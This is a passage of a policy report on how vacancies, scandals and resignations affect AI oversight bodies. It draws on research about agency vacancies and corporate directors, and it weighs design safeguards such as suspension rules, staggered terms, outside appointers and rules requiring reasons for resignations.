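The federal Office of Personnel Management is a good example. It had a long-standing backlog of retirement claims, which staff processed by hand in an abandoned limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Kathleen McGettigan, an experienced career official, ran the office for the first half of 2021 while it waited for a confirmed director. Automating the claims would have taken years and needed help from hundreds of other agencies. McGettigan could not expect to finish the job, and a successor might have dropped it, so neither staff nor outsiders had much reason to put effort into it.

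The survey answers fit this explanation. Piper and Lewis found that respondents at agencies with long vacancies reported less investment in the agency's future and lower job satisfaction. Political appointees and congressional committees also made less effort to get these agencies what they needed. The sense of urgency did not clearly drop. Staff may be working as hard as ever, but on tasks they can finish soon.

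This distinction helps explain the European cases. Italy's authority kept issuing decisions with an empty seat and three members under investigation, and most of those decisions could be handled one file at a time. The UK regulator's backlog and AI code are more like the retirement claims, because both need someone to choose a direction and stay with it.

Vacancies are easily confused with turnover. The Department of Veterans Affairs had four confirmed or acting secretaries during Trump's first term but spent only about four months without a confirmed one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had one leader for the whole term, but never a confirmed one. Piper and Lewis found no clear effect of turnover after accounting for vacancy length. In Richardson and colleagues' study, more changes of leader were associated with slightly better ratings, by about 0.1 points per change.

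These results suggest that the number of directors CAISI had in 2026 is less worrying than the months it spent without a permanent one. They don't show that agencies should change their heads more often, because presidents may be quicker to replace people in the agencies they care about.

Stand-ins also have advantages. Career officials often know the agency better than the appointees they replace, and an agency may do better without a bad appointee than with one. O'Connell, writing for the Center for Effective Government, concludes that stand-ins generally hurt performance and accountability but sometimes bring needed expertise and lead to a better nominee.

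The biggest weakness in the vacancy research is that poor performance may cause vacancies, since struggling agencies may find it harder to attract a permanent head. Piper and Lewis checked whether 2014 ratings of an agency's workforce predicted how long its top job later stayed empty. They found no clear relationship, though the estimate linked lower ratings to longer vacancies.

They also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to undermine their result. It would need to explain about 26% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and performance to reduce the estimated effect to zero, but only about 5% to make the effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. A hidden factor of that size is plausible. For example, a cabinet secretary who neglects one part of a department might both leave its top job empty and give it too little support.

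Slow nominations and confirmations, not scandals, caused many of these vacancies, so the studies come closer to measuring the effect of a vacancy alone. A scandal could add to that effect, for example if good candidates do not want to follow a disgraced predecessor.

### Directors who leave after a failure

Company directors are a closer match for many AI overseers, since they work part-time, depend on managers for information and have reputations to protect elsewhere. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, studied 409 companies that restated their accounts between 1997 and 2001. At the companies that had overstated their profits, 48% of the outside directors left within three years after the restatement was announced, compared with 14% in the three years before.

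A before-and-after comparison would therefore suggest that the restatement increased director departures by 34 percentage points. Srinivasan also looked at companies that had not restated their accounts but were in the same industries and had similar performance, and 33% of their directors left. The difference between the two groups is 15 points, less than half the before-and-after increase. Poor performance probably drives many directors out whether or not the accounts were wrong.

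Directors of the companies that had overstated profits also lost 25% of their seats on other boards. The losses were greater for more serious restatements and for members of the audit committee, who were directly responsible for checking the accounts. Legal penalties were much lighter. Lawsuits named only 78 of the 2,016 outside directors in the whole sample, and none of the directors paid any part of the settlements for which Srinivasan could find details.

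These departures look like punishment by reputation, but some directors may have left because the job had become unpleasant. *The Consequences of Restatements for Outside Directors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reviewed the research and found it divided on whether boards push these directors out or the directors choose to go. Researchers mostly infer the reason from public data instead of asking the directors. It was also still unknown whether the penalties improved a company's later accounts.

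The same review found that directors were less likely to lose their seats if the chief executive was particularly powerful. If that also holds at AI companies, a dominant chief executive could protect the directors who failed to supervise him.

### Directors who leave before the bad news

In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) studied departures that come before trouble is public. They followed independent directors at 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010 and recorded 7,154 departures, many of them routine retirements. They predicted who would leave using each director's age, other jobs and attendance, and in one version the company's performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if they had estimated a more than 75% chance that the director would stay another year. About 30% of departures were surprises.

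Companies were more likely to have trouble in the 12 months after a surprise departure.

| Event in the next 12 months | Average rate | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme one-month fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

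Expected departures predicted none of this. The official explanations were not very informative, as with many resignations from AI bodies. In a sample of 361 announcements, only two of those for surprise departures mentioned a disagreement with management, and the vast majority gave no reason or a personal one.

The departures might have caused the trouble by leaving the board short of a good member at the wrong time. Or the directors might have seen trouble coming and left to protect their reputations. A made-up example shows how the second explanation can produce the pattern by itself. Suppose 100 companies out of 1,000 are heading for trouble, and directors quit unexpectedly at 20% of them but at only 5% of the healthy ones. Then 65 companies have a surprise departure, and 20 of those (31%) are heading for trouble, compared with 9% of the other 935. Trouble is more than three times as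 common after a surprise departure, even though the departures did no harm in this example.

To separate the two explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied the deaths of 124 directors. These directors did not leave because they expected trouble, so if losing a director causes trouble, trouble should also follow their deaths. The researchers found no clear fall in profitability and no clear rise in bad events overall, which suggests that most of the directors in the main sample had expected trouble before they left.

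There were so few deaths that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out real harm. Extreme falls in the share price became somewhat more common, so a departure may sometimes cause part of the damage. This is still a stronger test than any in the vacancy studies, which have no event like a death to distinguish agencies that lost a head by chance from those already in decline.

### Which findings carry over to AI oversight

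The finding most likely to apply to AI oversight institutions is that temporary leadership delays long-term work. The delay depends on staff and outsiders expecting the boss to change soon, which can happen at a testing institute or a data protection regulator just as it can at a US agency. For commissions, Richardson and colleagues counted the months without a chair, so their results are also relevant to a board like the UK's new Information Commission. They have little relevance to the UN's scientific panel, where 39 members would remain if one left. The size of the effect could be quite different for AI, where a year's delay may mean that a regulator finishes its guidance after companies have replaced the models it covers.

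Unexpected resignations are probably a warning sign in AI oversight too, because overseers, like directors, often know about problems before the public does. Chris Fall's departure from CAISI, after the White House had reportedly begun to restrict the institute, would fit that pattern. But the warning is weak, since about 78% of the companies had none of the bad events in the year after a surprise departure. A single unexplained resignation from an AI body should therefore raise suspicion only a little.

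The research on trust is harder to apply. Most regulators lack the loyal supporters who excuse politicians, so a regulator might lose more trust from the same offence. Where an overseer is already a political symbol, as Kay Coles James was at Google, people are more likely to divide along party lines. A finding from a credible investigator will probably count for more than an accusation from an opponent, but we can't use the percentages of votes lost to estimate how much a company's respect for its regulator would fall.

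The finding that trust recovers after financial restatements probably applies least well to AI regulators. Investors could see new accounts within months of a chief executive's dismissal, and they had money at stake in judging them correctly. An AI regulator could replace its head just as quickly, but if its important cases take two or three years, companies and the public will have little to judge the new head by until those cases end.

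## Rules that limit the damage

Some of the AI bodies that got into trouble lacked a rule that other institutions already use. For example, Google's council members did not know who else would be serving, and nobody could suspend the UK's Information Commissioner. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) examine the choices a company faces in setting up a board, including how members join and leave and whether the company has to follow their decisions. They found no design that suits every company. Most safeguards also have a drawback, because a rule that makes it easy to remove a bad overseer usually makes it easy to remove a good one too.

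### Before the appointment

Vetting means looking into candidates' past jobs, investments, public statements and treatment of colleagues before announcing their names. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first members. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which rules on what can stay on Facebook and Instagram.

Google would have learned little from searching Kay Coles James's record, since her views were public. Showing the list of names to the other members and some employees before the launch would have been more useful. But colleagues and staff can then object to anyone with strong opinions, and a panel that offends nobody may not give very good advice. Vetting is also poor at detecting workplace misconduct unless a candidate's former staff will talk frankly.

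A public register of interests lists each member's employers, grants and investments, ideally with amounts. It helps most with scandals over undisclosed ties, because a link that the body has already published and explained is much less newsworthy. The drawbacks are that members lose some privacy, which will put some candidates off, and that someone has to check the entries.

Recusal causes little disruption if a member has a tie to one company among many, but it can leave too few people to decide. Suppose a board has nine members and a quorum of five, and four of them used to work for the same AI company. Only five can vote on that company's cases, so the board can't decide them if one of the five is ill. The board could lower the quorum for such cases, but then three or four people might decide the most important ones.

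A ban on all industry ties would shrink the pool of experts and make it slower to replace someone who leaves. It seems better to ban only current financial interests, such as shares in a company the institution oversees, and to use recusal for past jobs.

### While someone investigates

A suspension rule takes an overseer off cases while an independent person looks into a complaint. With such a rule, the UK regulator would not have had to rely on John Edwards's cooperation, and one could have helped Italy's authority in January 2026. The rule needs to specify who can suspend an overseer, for how long and on what evidence. The investigation of Edwards took about fifteen weeks to find a case to answer, so a limit of three months, extendable once, would be realistic. The overseer should stay on full pay, because a suspension is not a finding of guilt.

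Opponents may use complaints to choose who decides a case. A company that expects a large fine might avoid it by getting just one hostile board member suspended before the board decides. Whoever orders a suspension must therefore consider the strength of the evidence as well as the seriousness of the accusation, and should not work for the government or for anyone the body oversees.

Suspension also works badly if the complaint is about every member, as in Italy. The law could provide a list of substitutes, such as former members or retired judges, though they would probably need time to catch up on AI.

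For a body with a single head, the substitute is a named deputy. The UK regulator had one, but some powers stayed with Edwards for most of his absence. A better rule would transfer every power automatically on the day the head is suspended. It would also give the deputy the same protection against dismissal as the head, and require a second named deputy in case the first is implicated too.

A capable deputy makes filling the vacancy less urgent, so a government may take longer to do it. Acting heads tend to put off long-term work, so the deputy's powers should come with a deadline for appointing a permanent head.

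### Removal only for stated reasons

Many laws protect overseers by listing the only grounds for dismissing them, as EU law does for data protection authorities. From 1914, US law allowed a president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and consumer protection, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these grounds. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), she was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

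On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the protection was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Congress therefore probably cannot protect the members of a future AI commission that issues binding rules or takes companies to court. It is less clear whether Congress could protect the head of an institute that only tests models and publishes the results, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power.

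The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and upheld its governors' protection from removal the same day. Trump had written to a governor, Lisa Cook, that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, and declared her removed. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that she sued and that a district court kept her in office while the case continued. The case shows that a list of permitted reasons for removal is not enough without a fair way to decide whether one applies, because the list offers very little protection if the person who wants an overseer gone can also decide that the accusation is true.

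For company panels, Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. They would never allow removal over the substance of a member's decisions. These rules should work against one badly behaved member, but if half the board is involved, no majority will vote to remove anyone.

Strong tenure protects corrupt overseers as well as honest ones, and better wording can't fix this because the rule has to apply before anyone knows whether the accused is corrupt. The best compromise is probably to make suspension fairly quick and removal hard. An honest overseer who is falsely accused then risks missing a few months of decisions but not losing the job. Suspension also stops a corrupt overseer from using the powers of the office, even if they keep the title and salary for years. Repeated suspensions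 could still be abused, so the law would have to limit those too.

The Congressional Research Service also describes ways to restrain a president without restricting dismissals. Congress could require a quorum, which would let the Senate stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members. It could also require a supermajority for decisions, so that at least one minority-party member has to agree. Either rule could make an agency slow or unable to act. A quorum rule might help a president who wants weak oversight of AI, since he could dismiss enough members to shut the agency down and then nominate nobody.

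### How often a body cannot act

A made-up example shows how much difference a board makes, and when it makes none. Suppose a regulator has a single head, with a 5% chance each year of a forced exit, and it takes nine months to appoint a replacement. Ignoring normal retirements, the post is occupied for an average of 20 years and then empty for 0.75 years. It is therefore empty for 0.75 out of every 20.75 years, or 3.6% of the time. With r for the yearly risk and D for the years needed to replace someone, the formula is:

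p = rD / (1 + rD)

Now suppose a board of nine has the same risk for each seat and needs five members for a quorum. It cannot act when five or more seats are empty at once. If the exits are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, the chance of this at any given time is:

P = Σ C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, adding up the results for k = 5 to 9

Here k is the number of empty seats, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the nine seats. With p at 3.6%, P is about 0.0007%, or less than four minutes a year.

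But board members often get into trouble together. If there is also a 1% yearly chance of a scandal that empties the whole board for nine months, that alone stops the board for 0.75 out of every 100.75 years, or 0.7% of the time. This is about a thousand times the figure for independent exits, even though each member is five times as likely to leave alone in a given year as in the shared scandal.

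| Invented arrangement | Share of time it cannot act | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Single head without a deputy, nine months to replace | 3.6% | 13 days |
| Single head without a deputy, 18 months to replace | 7.0% | 25 days |
| Board of nine, independent exits, nine months to replace | 0.0007% | 4 minutes |
| Board of nine, independent exits, three years to replace | 0.3% | 1 day |
| Board of nine, nine months to replace, with the shared scandal | 0.7% | 3 days |

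Shared causes matter most. Expanding the board from nine seats to fifteen would reduce the four minutes further but would not change the three days. Making the shared scandal less likely, or replacing the board faster afterwards, would help much more.

Many causes can affect several members of an AI oversight body at once. Most of Axon's ethics board left over one announcement, and the Italian inquiry partly concerns expenses that the members ran up together. A single official who can dismiss everyone is another shared cause, as happened with the US vaccine committee. The true risk for a board is therefore probably much closer to the last row of the table than to the third.

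An outside auditor could approve members' expenses, so that the members do not all rely on the same lax habits. Different institutions could also each appoint some of the members. Neither measure would have kept Axon's board together, because its members deliberately resigned as a group.

### Staggered terms and deadlines

When terms are staggered, only some members' terms end at a time. On a nine-member board with six-year terms, for example, three members could leave every two years. This avoids the problem Italy will face in July 2027, when its whole board's term ends at once, and makes it harder for one government to choose every member.

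Staggered terms can also limit the damage from a scandal involving several members, because newer members were not there during the misconduct. If the misconduct ended four years ago, six of the nine members have joined since, enough for a quorum of five. Staggered terms don't help if the misconduct is recent or if the newer members adopted the same practices.

Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms once most of its founders have left and their special voting shares no longer exist. Staggered terms mean that a bad majority takes years to replace. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that American companies once favoured them as a defence against hostile takeovers, but that most large companies now elect all their directors every year, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders. At an AI company, slower change could protect safety-minded directors from impatient investors,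 but it could equally keep complacent directors in place.

A deadline for filling seats shortens vacancies. In the table, the board loses its quorum more than 400 times as often when filling a seat takes three years instead of nine months, even without a shared scandal. But a deadline does little if nothing happens when the government or parliament misses it, so the law could pass the choice to somebody else, such as a senior court, after six months. Letting the old member stay until a successor arrives is simpler and works well for ordinary retirements, but it is no use when a member leaves in disgrace. Any deadline also increases the risk of a rushed choice, which can lead to another scandal.

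A vacancy can cost a group its majority on a board even when enough members remain for a quorum. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's board as it stood in early October. An outside trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust did not have the majority it was entitled to until it filled the seat.

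### Appointers outside the company

A scandal is less likely to bring in friendlier overseers if the company or government they oversee doesn't choose them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most ambitious attempt at this by an AI company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees" who elect and remove most of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include electing the remaining directors. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither the founders nor the investors can install a friendly trustee directly.

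The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, but only three of them freely. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a report by TechCrunch, explains that if the trust wants to appoint the fourth, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of the employees. The company can therefore object to the appointment that gives the trust its majority. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee.

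Such a check is reasonable because trustees can make mistakes and nobody else can easily overrule them. But employees may not be neutral judges of a dispute between the trust and the company's leaders. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against its board in 2023, and many employees of AI companies own shares. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that crisis and asks who will be able to say no when Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests conflict. The answer will depend a good deal on whether the trust ever tries to remove a director the founders want to keep.

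Even trustees who own no shares in the company have a reason not to annoy its managers if they might want a job there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nobody has suggested that he was lenient as a trustee.

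A cooling-off period, which bars overseers from working for the company for a year or two after they leave, would reduce that temptation, but it would also make the role less attractive to the experts the trust needs. A two-year ban would last twice as long as a trustee's one-year term. One year might be a fair compromise, though it would have delayed Cuéllar's move until August 2027 and might have deterred him from becoming a trustee.

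An outside body that makes appointments also needs outside scrutiny. The agreement that governs Anthropic's trust is not public, as loops points out, so outsiders cannot check what rules would apply to a scandal among the trustees themselves. Publishing the agreement's rules on removal and conflicts of interest would have little downside for the company.

### Giving reasons for leaving

US securities rules already require public companies to explain some departures. Eckstein and Granov's *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* describes the procedure. When a director leaves, the company has four business days to file a notice (Form 8-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the director resigned because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the notice must briefly describe the circumstances, and the company must give the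 director a copy. A director who thinks the notice is wrong can write a letter explaining why, which the company must publish within two business days.

Before 2004, a company had to disclose such a disagreement only if the director formally asked it to, according to the New England Biz Law Update (2004). SEC estimates at the time imply that each notice under the newer rule would cost only about $750 in staff time and lawyers' fees.

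The rule can also apply to personnel scandals. SEC staff guidance, reproduced by the accounting firm PwC, covers a director whose colleagues asked them to resign over an alleged leak. If the director objects to how the board handled the accusation, the objection counts as a disagreement the company has to report. The guidance cites a 2007 case against Hewlett-Packard.

In practice, companies hardly ever report that a director resigned over a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov examined 3,825 director resignations at large US companies between 2016 and 2024 and found that the companies attributed only four to a disagreement. Most directors surely leave for ordinary reasons, but some probably left over disagreements that the companies didn't report. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company's filing mentioned no disagreement, but news reports later described his objections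 to Meta's expensive plans for virtual reality.

Eckstein and Granov think directors stay quiet because they fear lawsuits and don't want to look like troublemakers to other companies or embarrass their friends on the board. Two Delaware court decisions in 2013 increased the legal risk, since directors who resign in protest may face claims that they abandoned their duties. Most of the few open protests came after the dispute was already public, so investors learned little from them. Eckstein and Granov discuss tougher enforcement, clearer legal protection for directors who speak out in good faith, and making the directors themselves responsible for disclosure.

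An AI oversight body could improve on the rule by asking departing members to give their own reasons, publishing those reasons next to the institution's account, and promising not to use confidentiality agreements against the members. Nine members of Axon's board explained themselves voluntarily, but people who leave alone have less protection. Such a rule would have helped when Chris Fall left the US testing institute, because he and the Commerce Department would each have had to state whether they disagreed about anything.

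Misconduct cases are harder, because a full explanation could identify the people who complained. The body could instead publish the type of departure (a finding of misconduct, a disagreement or the end of a term) and name whoever made any finding. That would have told the public more than the UK regulator did in spring 2026, and it would not have exposed any witnesses. Some overseers might stay in office because a published reason would embarrass them, so the rule works best alongside a power to suspend them.

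Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the company must now report it if a director resigns over a disagreement. The SEC rule that requires this covers directors and senior executives but not the trustees who choose most of the directors, so a trustee could still resign in protest without any public explanation.
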